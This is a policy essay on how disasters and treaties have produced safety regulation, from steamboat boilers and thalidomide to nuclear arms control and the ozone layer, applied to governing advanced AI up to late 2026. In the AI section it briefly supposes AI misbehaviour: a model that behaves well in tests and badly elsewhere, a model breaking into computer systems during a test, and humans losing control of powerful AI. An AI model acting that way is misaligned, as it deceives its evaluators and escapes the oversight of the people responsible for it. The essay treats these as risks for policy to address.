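Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. In June 1816 a boiler on the *Washington* blew up near Marietta, Ohio, scalding nearly all the crew and killing several of them. A year later a panel advising Philadelphia's city council admitted that it didn't know why boilers exploded, but recommended testing them and fitting two safety valves, one locked to prevent tampering. The city forwarded the advice to the state legislature, which ignored it, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

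Congress spent the next two decades reacting to explosions without passing a law. After an explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, a House bill failed for lack of time. An explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed perhaps 60 at Memphis in 1830, and the government then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, about $1,500 to investigate. In 1832 a House committee proposed licences and regular boiler tests, but it doubted its own proposals and they did not become law. President Jackson asked for a law in 1833 without success.

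Researchers at the Franklin Institute finished studying boiler explosions in 1837. They had blown up boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including the belief that water inside a hot boiler turned into explosive gas. The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, but the House did not. Then in April the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. By July Congress had passed the first federal safety law for a private industry.

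It was a bad law. The legal scholar Mashaw (2008) describes how inspection became little more than a tax. Federal judges chose the inspectors, often without knowing anything about them, and the Act gave no criteria for a sound boiler. The owner paid the inspector five dollars for each inspection, so inspectors competed to be lenient and captains could shop around from port to port. Congress also told engineers to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which seemed to cause explosions in some circumstances.

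The Act otherwise relied on the courts. It let prosecutors charge careless captains and engineers with manslaughter, but juries were unwilling to convict. In ten years there were only 18 federal prosecutions and nine convictions, and six of the nine penalties were reduced or cancelled. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages. By 1842 insurers had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions. So neither liability nor insurance made up for the poor inspections.

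Congress took another 14 years to pass a better law. A Senate committee had already recommended many of its technical rules in 1840, and in 1844 steamboat engineers in Cincinnati had asked for engineers to be licensed. In the eight months before the law passed in August 1852, seven explosions killed more than 700 people, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*.

The new Act put inspectors on a government salary and gave them power to license engineers and pilots. A boat could not carry passengers without a certificate from the inspectors. Nine supervising inspectors heard appeals, met every year to make rules and collected accident statistics. Every boiler had to pass a test at one and a half times its working pressure. Every boat also needed a locked safety valve, which the Philadelphia panel had suggested 35 years earlier.

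Official figures showed 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act and 315 in the five years after it. Mashaw warns that the first number came from newspapers, which almost certainly exaggerated. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) compiled better data for the western rivers and measured explosions against the distance passengers and crew travelled. They found no effect of the 1838 Act, but after the 1852 Act explosions per mile averaged more than 60% below what the earlier trend predicted.

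That earlier trend is the best evidence here for the view that industries become safer without government. Between 1825 and 1851, explosions per mile fell by about 93% as builders learned from experience and fitted better pumps and gauges. But travel grew so much that explosions still became more common. Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply 4 explosions in 1825, 16 in 1852 and only 5 in 1853. By 1860 the gap between the actual and predicted rates had narrowed, so the Act seems to have brought forward some progress that would have come anyway. One historian estimated that explosions killed some 3,270 Americans between 1816 and 1848. Explosions continued after 1852, and one on the *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people in 1865.

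### Medicines: Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

In the early 1930s, an American company could legally sell a medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted a stronger law, and its supporters introduced a bill in 1933. To make the case, officials exhibited legal products that were dangerous or useless, such as an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a tonic containing radium. A reporter called the exhibition the "American Chamber of Horrors". The bill stalled in Congress for five years, according to FDA's *Part II*, a history of the 1938 Act. During that time, a new drug called dinitrophenol killed and blinded people.

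In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold sulfanilamide, a drug for treating infections, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the FDA put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search for the remaining bottles and recovered 234 of the 240 gallons. Its only legal ground for seizing the product was that the word "elixir" on the label implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to seize it.

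The first reports of deaths reached the American Medical Association on 11 October 1937. President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, less than nine months later. Congress could act that quickly because it already had a bill. The disaster also led legislators to add a requirement that companies show a new drug to be safe before selling it.

That requirement mattered in September 1960, when an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, found the evidence closer to testimonials than to proper clinical studies and sent the application back. The company complained to Kelsey's superiors, who supported her. In early 1961 she learned that the drug could damage nerves and asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy. Late that year doctors in Germany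 and Australia showed that it caused severe birth defects. By then companies had sold the drug in 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, and it had harmed 8,000 to 10,000 babies.

Senator Estes Kefauver had meanwhile been trying to change American drug law for a different reason. He began hearings in 1959 because he thought medicines were too expensive. Witnesses also told him that some drugs didn't work. His 1961 bill met opposition from the industry, doctors and members of his own party. FDA historian John Swann writes in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that the American press paid little attention to thalidomide until Kefauver and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*. The paper ran it in July 1962. Both houses passed a revised bill unanimously on 2 October.

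*Orphans in the Market* notes that Kefauver's law passed without most of the measures to increase price competition that he had started with. Its main new requirement was that companies prove a drug effective, which would have done little about thalidomide, since the drug worked well as a sedative. Other provisions addressed the disaster more directly, and the FDA itself drafted some of them, according to its *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Under the 1938 Act, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. The new law ended that and gave the agency more control over experiments on patients. Thalidomide's American distributor had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for "investigation", and about ten affected births in the United States followed.

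Critics think Congress drew the wrong lesson. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who believe the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market. Laboratories seldom used the kind of rodent that would have revealed the danger, and trials were too small to detect it. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the 1938 and 1962 laws "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that tied drug development to unreliable animal tests.

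The criticism of the tests looks sound, but the FDA did keep thalidomide off the American market, even under the weaker 1938 law. That law let Kelsey keep asking for evidence without knowing what was wrong with the drug, and after about 14 months, evidence of harm arrived from countries that had allowed it. The FDA's success therefore depended partly on the drug being released elsewhere first. AI companies usually offer a new model in many countries within days, which leaves regulators in one country little time to learn from harm in another.

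### COVID-19

Governments had warnings about pandemics before COVID-19. After the respiratory disease SARS killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote their International Health Regulations. Since 2007 the regulations have required countries to build systems for detecting and reporting outbreaks, but countries that fall short face no penalty. In September 2019 a panel set up by the WHO and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. American officials had spent much of that year rehearsing their response to an imagined flu pandemic that began in China. They found that they did not know who would be in charge and that they would run short of supplies.

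The first known death from COVID-19 came in January 2020. Scientists and companies produced vaccines within a year, helped by research that governments had funded long before. But many countries ran short of masks and tests, as the American exercise had predicted. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, counting indirect ones.

COVID-19 suggests that a disaster's severity isn't enough to produce good law. DeLeo and colleagues studied mentions of infectious diseases in the *New York Times* and the Congressional Record from 1995 to 2020. They found that COVID-19 profoundly changed what journalists and legislators discussed, but that it wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because experts had expected a pandemic, this one unfolded over months, and it affected the whole world instead of one place. They saw little sign at that stage of lessons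 that would help with the next outbreak.

The record since then is mixed. In December 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but the Trump administration left it largely unstaffed in 2025. That August the American health department cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that had arrived first in 2020. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed its most disputed part, on how countries share virus samples and the vaccines developed from them. Stronger International Health Regulations took effect that September, but the United States rejected them, and in January 2026 it left the WHO.

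Disagreement about the pandemic helps explain this. People still dispute whether the virus came from an animal market or a laboratory, and the two answers call for different laws. Masks, school closures and vaccines became partisan issues in several countries, so people who wanted to prepare for another pandemic had to reopen arguments many voters were tired of.

### Asteroids

Governments began searching for dangerous asteroids although no impact had killed anybody in modern times. In 1980 scientists proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. A NASA working group recommended a systematic search in 1992. Two years later, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some as large as the Earth. In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. It met that goal by 2011, slightly late. In 2022 it changed the orbit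 of a harmless asteroid by deliberately crashing a spacecraft into it.

The search for dangerous asteroids is a case of governing a catastrophic risk in advance, but it was about as easy as such a case can be. For most of the 2000s, the search cost NASA about $4 million a year. No company makes money from asteroids, so no industry lobbied against looking for them. One country could do most of the work without asking others to give anything up. Astronomers can also calculate an asteroid's path years ahead and check each other's results, so there is little room for dispute about whether it is dangerous.

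Even then, Congress did not fully fund the work it ordered. In 2005 it told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. An asteroid that size could destroy a city or devastate a region if it hit Earth. By the deadline, astronomers had found fewer than half of them.

Here are the lags in all five cases:

| Hazard | Early warning | First deaths or injuries | First binding national or international rule | Did the rule work? |
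|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers (US) | 1817, Philadelphia panel | 1816 | 1838 | No, but the 1852 Act did |
| Untested medicines (US) | 1933, reform bill | Several drugs before 1937, then the Elixir | 1938 | Largely; it kept thalidomide off the market |
| Thalidomide | Early 1961, reports of nerve damage | Late 1950s, abroad | 1962 | Disputed |
| COVID-19 | 2003, SARS | January 2020 | 2007, revised Health Regulations | Poorly in 2020; the version of 2025 is untested |
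| Asteroids | 1980, dinosaur hypothesis | None in modern times | 2005, search target | Target missed |

### When accidents lead to adequate law

The most obvious condition for an accident to lead to a law is that people can see the harm. When a steamboat exploded, the harm was immediately visible. But thalidomide damaged babies months before anyone could see it, and doctors found the cause only after several years of rare birth defects.

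People must also be able to trace the harm to its source. The American Medical Association's laboratory quickly identified the poison in the Elixir, so Congress knew what kind of mistake it had to prevent. COVID-19 killed far more people, but nobody could say with the same confidence which mistake, if any, had caused it.

Accidents can lead to laws only if a society survives them in good enough shape to learn from them. Congress's first steamboat law failed, but Congress could try again because each explosion killed at most a few hundred people.

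Repetition helps because one accident is easy to dismiss as bad luck or a single firm's incompetence. Even the Elixir disaster, after which Congress acted, was not the first accident, since several other drugs had already killed or injured people while the bill was pending.

Finally, somebody needs to have a proposal ready. All the American laws in these cases drew on bills or recommendations that predated the disasters that got them passed. Such a proposal can still be poor, as in 1838, or aimed at another problem, as in 1962. But if nobody has one, attention is likely to go to relief for the victims, as it did with hurricanes.

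Congress could take 14 years to correct its mistake on steamboats because it was still regulating much the same machine. The western steamboat engine had more or less reached its final form by the end of the 1830s, so the safety measures that a Senate committee recommended in 1840 still made sense in 1852.

### Would advanced AI meet these conditions?

AI best meets the condition that proposals already exist, since researchers, companies and legislators have written many. Whether it meets the other conditions depends on the kind of harm. Families suing over a chatbot's advice can name the product they blame, but victims of terrorism might never learn that the attackers had used a model. A model that behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere might do damage for some time before anyone noticed. Even a visible disaster might not lead to a law if experts were evenly split over whether to blame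 the model or the person using it.

Society can pass laws in response to an accident only if it survives, and this condition matters most for the worst risks. If people permanently lost control of very powerful AI systems, nobody could pass the equivalent of the 1852 Act. Governments would probably survive a severe engineered pandemic, but waiting to learn from one would be a terrible way to make policy.

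The usual reply, close to Christiano's in 2013, is that smaller accidents will come first. This is reasonable to expect for many dangers. Companies now use huge numbers of AI systems for many kinds of work, so an unreliable system should usually cause many minor failures before a major one. A series of AI security incidents in 2026 did prompt companies and governments to respond.

Small accidents can prompt laws that prevent a large one only if they resemble it. A model that breaks into a computer system during a test is a fair warning about models that break into more important systems. But there may be no small accident to warn of a model helping somebody build a biological weapon, because the attempt either fails unnoticed or starts an outbreak. Small accidents can also mislead legislators. After a year of embarrassing chatbot errors, they might require better chatbots and think they had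 dealt with the risks of AI.

The small accidents also have to come early enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that Congress acts only after three of them, that they happen eight months apart on average, and that drafting a law and putting it into effect takes another 18 months. From a starting point with no accidents, the law arrives after

(3 × 8) + 18 = 42 months.

If the first system capable of a catastrophe is 36 months away, the law will arrive six months too late. If a bill were already as far advanced as the drug bill was in 1937, the last step might take eight months, and the law would arrive after 32 months, four months before the system.

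A government agency can sometimes prepare the bill without a campaign from outside. In the 1930s the FDA's staff gathered the evidence and pressed for a new law, because regulating medicines was already their job. Steamboats had no such agency in 1838, which may partly explain why Congress got its first steamboat law so wrong.

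## How states reach treaties: nuclear weapons and the ozone layer

Congress could deal with steamboat explosions by itself because the boats, their owners and most of the victims were American. One country's law is a weaker defence against advanced AI. A thief can copy a model's weights to another continent, and an epidemic that started with a model's help would spread across borders. Strict rules in one country may also let a rival abroad take the lead.

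A country or bloc with a large market can regulate some foreign companies. Companies that want European customers must obey the European Union's AI Act wherever they are based. But the Act can't restrain a foreign company that sells nothing in Europe, or a foreign army.

Governments will jointly restrain themselves only if they share an interest in doing so, can check that the others comply, and can tolerate the losses involved. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, has no inspectors to check compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it.

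The checks have to be better when the prize for cheating is larger. Suppose, as an invented example, that a state gains 100 units by secretly breaking a treaty but loses 300 if others catch it. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, cheating doesn't pay when

*p* × 300 > (1 − *p*) × 100,

which means *p* must be above 25%. If the secret gain were 1,000, *p* would have to be above about 77%.

### Nuclear weapons: 23 years to a general treaty

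In late 1945 many of the physicists who had built the atomic bomb, including Szilárd, lobbied for international control of it. In January 1946, the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution created a commission to work out how. American advisers then proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. They reasoned that inspectors could not reliably tell peaceful work from military work, so no single country should do either.

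The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version in June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and the controls set up later, and it would not give up its veto. The commission approved the plan by ten votes to none in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

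The offer would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors while only the United States had the bomb. Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build one, so a more generous offer might have failed too. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The next proposal required much less of countries. In December 1953, a few months after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, President Eisenhower suggested an agency to spread peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Countries got help with reactors and in return let inspectors check that they did not divert nuclear material to weapons. Few countries had to give anything up, and the inspectors saw only what governments agreed to show them. The trade in peaceful technology also helped India, which made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in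 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied.

Public pressure mattered more for the next treaty. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was far more powerful than its designers expected. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. India's prime minister called for a halt to testing within weeks. The chemist Linus Pauling collected the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists, and volunteers in St. Louis gathered children's baby teeth, which contained rising amounts of radioactive strontium.

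The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the Americans followed. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet leaders. In the following months, the two sides could not agree on how to check for underground tests. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviets offered three. They therefore left underground tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which banned tests in the air, in space and under water. Each side could detect those tests from its own territory. Negotiators finished the treaty in less than two weeks.

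The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China refused to sign and continued testing in the atmosphere for years. It did little to slow the arms race, because the superpowers kept testing underground. Campaigners had made fallout a political problem, and governments chose the solution that restricted their weapons programmes least.

Ireland began pressing the United Nations for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. The superpowers took more interest after France tested a bomb in 1960 and China did in 1964, partly because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted West Germany to be next. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. It lets the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep theirs, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons, accepts IAEA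 inspections and gets access to peaceful nuclear technology.

| Agreement | Years after 1945 | What prompted it | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | 1 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and scientists' lobbying | Very little |
| IAEA, 1957 | 12 | Soviet progress and hopes for nuclear power | Military programmes |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | 18 | Fallout, protest and the Cuban crisis | Underground tests |
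| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 | French and Chinese bombs, and fear of more | The arsenals of five states |

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since American protection and pressure also persuaded several allies not to build them. The treaty also has gaps. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and then tested a bomb. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member.

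The world was also lucky to avoid nuclear war before the 1963 test ban. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to later accounts from the Soviet side, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

### The ozone layer: 13 years from hypothesis to treaty

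In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that propelled most spray cans and cooled most refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the gas that shields life from that same light:

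Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle many thousands of times.

Before anyone had observed any loss of ozone, American consumers stopped buying many sprays and some manufacturers switched to other propellants. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. These bans cost little because other propellants and simple pumps already existed. They did not cover refrigeration, foam or the cleaning of electronics, where CFC use kept growing.

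In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, promising research and cooperation but no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s, a loss that no model had predicted and that became known as the "ozone hole".

DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it had promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were a health hazard, but it cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. An American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, then sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for not going beyond the aerosol ban, and won a 1987 deadline for a decision. In September 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits.

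DuPont had clear commercial reasons to support a treaty. If the United States was going to regulate CFCs, a treaty would bind European competitors too. The substitutes would also cost several times as much as CFCs, so customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. But the company supported limits, not a phase-out. As late as 4 March 1988, its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, a large scientific panel reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere too. Before the end of that month, six months after the treaty, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

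The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required its members to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got ten extra years. The Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, which removed the advantage of staying out.

Much of the science was unsettled when governments signed. They did not know what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and rival theories blamed the solar cycle or changing winds. Research aircraft were still flying into the hole that month to find the cause, and the strongest evidence that chlorine was to blame came from those flights. No one had clearly measured ozone loss outside Antarctica. The US National Academy of Sciences had estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%.

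Governments could sign anyway because the expected benefits exceeded the costs even on cautious assumptions. The EPA put the long-run cost to the United States at $21 billion. It valued the benefits, mostly lives saved from skin cancer, at about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined and $1.4 trillion if none did. Even if the lower figure were ten times too high, the United States would have gained by acting alone. This is the opposite of the prisoner's dilemma that James Miller described for AI.

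As first written, the Protocol was too weak to protect the ozone layer, but its members had included a way to strengthen it. They can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up cuts in chemicals the Protocol already covers, and the decision binds every member without new ratifications. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use completely by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

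Chlorine levels in the stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have fallen since, and researchers have measured the first signs of healing over Antarctica. In the 2022 scientific assessment, scientists projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising because someone was violating the ban, and air samples pointed to eastern China. Emissions dropped again soon after the discovery became public.

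### Where advanced AI fits

| | Nuclear weapons in the 1960s | CFCs in 1987 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Five states by 1964 | A small group of chemical companies, mostly in rich countries | A few companies, mainly in the United States and China |
| Substitutes | An ally's protection, for some states | Ready for sprays and within reach for most other uses | None that promises the same profit or power |
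| Verification | Easy for tests in the air, hard underground | Production and trade figures, backed by air samples | Large data centres are visible, but what they compute is not |
| Industry interest | Reactor makers gained from peaceful trade | The leading producers could sell the replacement | Companies gain by continuing, though some leaders want binding rules |

AI resembles CFCs in having few producers, but in most other ways it looks more like nuclear weapons, and in some ways it looks even harder to govern. CFCs stay in the air for decades, where any country can sample them. A warhead needs uranium or plutonium from large, expensive plants. A trained model is a file, and its owner can copy it without leaving a trace that a foreign government could detect.

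Computer chips are the best candidate for the role that uranium plays in nuclear treaties. Frontier training uses huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and the United States already controls their export. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the most advanced chip China can buy from Nvidia is the second-tier H200, and that in November the US Commerce Department also moved against Chinese use of rented chips in overseas data centres. These controls suggest that inspectors could count chips. But the United States uses them to compete with China, which has no reason to help enforce them. A treaty would need both governments to open their data centres to some form of checking, and it would have to keep up with new methods that get the same result from fewer chips.

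A country might also gain far more by cheating on an AI agreement than by cheating on a nuclear test ban. One secret underground explosion would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads. If a secret training run could produce a decisive advantage, both sides would demand near-certain detection before they agreed to stop.

This comparison could change if American and Chinese leaders became convinced that nobody could control the next generation of AI. They would then expect building it to hurt their own countries too, so restraint would make sense even for a country acting alone, as it did with CFCs. But Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told reporters in November 2026 that America's technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which implies that he still expects the country to gain from being ahead.

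### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

The summits then turned to other subjects. The Paris meeting of February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its final statement. Much of the discussion at the New Delhi meeting a year later, the AI Impact Summit, was about economic development and access to the technology. None of these meetings produced a treaty or gave anyone the power to inspect a company or a data centre.

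### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments on AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations.

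The UN's AI panel must report every year, whereas the climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel, which richer countries fiercely opposed. Everybody wanted to keep the panel independent of technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. Governments settled the dispute over working methods by adopting a vague text.

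The UN scientific panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and leads the separate International AI Safety Report, said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva the following week, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries. EJIL:Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) examined the statements that governments submitted and found that they said very little about a forum to stop AI from endangering peace or security, and that governments were divided even on human rights. The subject most likely to produce commitments was access to AI for countries that lack it. Poorer countries reasonably want this, and the IAEA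 grew out of a similar offer of technology. But the IAEA attached inspections to its help, and participants in Geneva did not agree on an equivalent.

The Dialogue's chairs admitted that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the second meeting will be in New York in May 2027, and its chairs must seek "common understandings" in time for a review that September.

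American policy is now a large obstacle to anything stronger. In 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military uses of AI. The next time a similar resolution came up, the United States voted against it, alongside Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi, because it feared a first step towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

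### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have made more progress with each other than through the United Nations. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed under President Trump until the two governments agreed to a new round at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

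China and the US held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month and announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

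The comparison is a good one, but an alert channel is useful only if both sides know when to use it, and neither government had explained which incidents would warrant an alert. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

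Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination to keep it under human control. China's official account of their meeting mentioned no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

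Bessent did report one result, an agreement between the two presidents that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the nuclear pledge of 2024. But neither side can easily check that the other is complying, because an outsider can't see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

### What binds anyone

No treaty limits how capable an AI system may become, requires tests before its release or lets foreign inspectors examine how a company trains it. The Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed it. It binds only the states that ratify it, and it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national security and lets each government choose how to apply its principles to private companies.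 Older treaties still apply to some uses of AI. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans making biological weapons whether or not AI is used, but it still has no inspectors.

The summit declarations, the UN Dialogue and the American and Chinese promises impose no legal duties on developers, but they may still be useful preparation. Washington and Moscow agreed on their own hotline in June 1963, about seven weeks before they signed the nuclear test ban. By then they had been arguing about a ban for eight years and had nearly gone to war.

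## What governments have done about advanced AI since 2023

A government can regulate the AI companies on its own territory without a treaty. The United States matters most here because most leading developers are American. It is also a hard test for the view that governments respond to danger by default, since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising to repeal AI rules.

### From Biden's order to the fight with the states

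President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any known model had used at the time, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order was modest. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, counts only two main kinds of regulation in it, one for AI developers and one for cloud-computing companies. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

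The administration then turned to state laws. Its allies in Congress tried to put a moratorium on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate took it out. On 11 December 2025, Trump instead signed an executive order against "onerous" state AI laws. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that a president can't cancel a state law this way, because an executive order only gives instructions to federal agencies. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and told other agencies to look for grants they could withhold.

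Bullock thought the lawsuits would probably fail against the best-known safety laws. Opponents of these laws argue that they burden trade between states, but the Supreme Court held in 2023 that a state law generally survives this objection unless it deliberately favours local businesses. The threat to grants was more serious because more than $21 billion of federal broadband money was potentially at stake, and losing its share would hurt a poor rural state more than California.

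A leaked draft of the order dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose significant catastrophic risk and criticised California's frontier AI law by name. The published version left out both passages. Seven months after the leak, the same administration forced two AI models off the market.

### California and New York

California's AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Legislators drew on the group's report when they wrote SB 53, and no disaster prompted them to act.

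SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing such risks and follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

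The main weakness of SB 53 is that each company writes its own plan. A company may also rewrite the plan, provided it publishes the new version and gives its reasons. So in February 2026 Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without that change in itself breaking the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of many precautions. Bullock calls SB 53 a "light-touch" law that requires documents every frontier developer already publishes. However, the law turns this voluntary practice into a duty, so a company can't abandon it when a competitor does.

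New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, days after Trump's order. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would also have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor had that ban removed in negotiations.

A state law can have effects outside the state, because a developer usually won't write one safety plan for Californians and another for everyone else. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, that the state's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

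### Mythos and the June order

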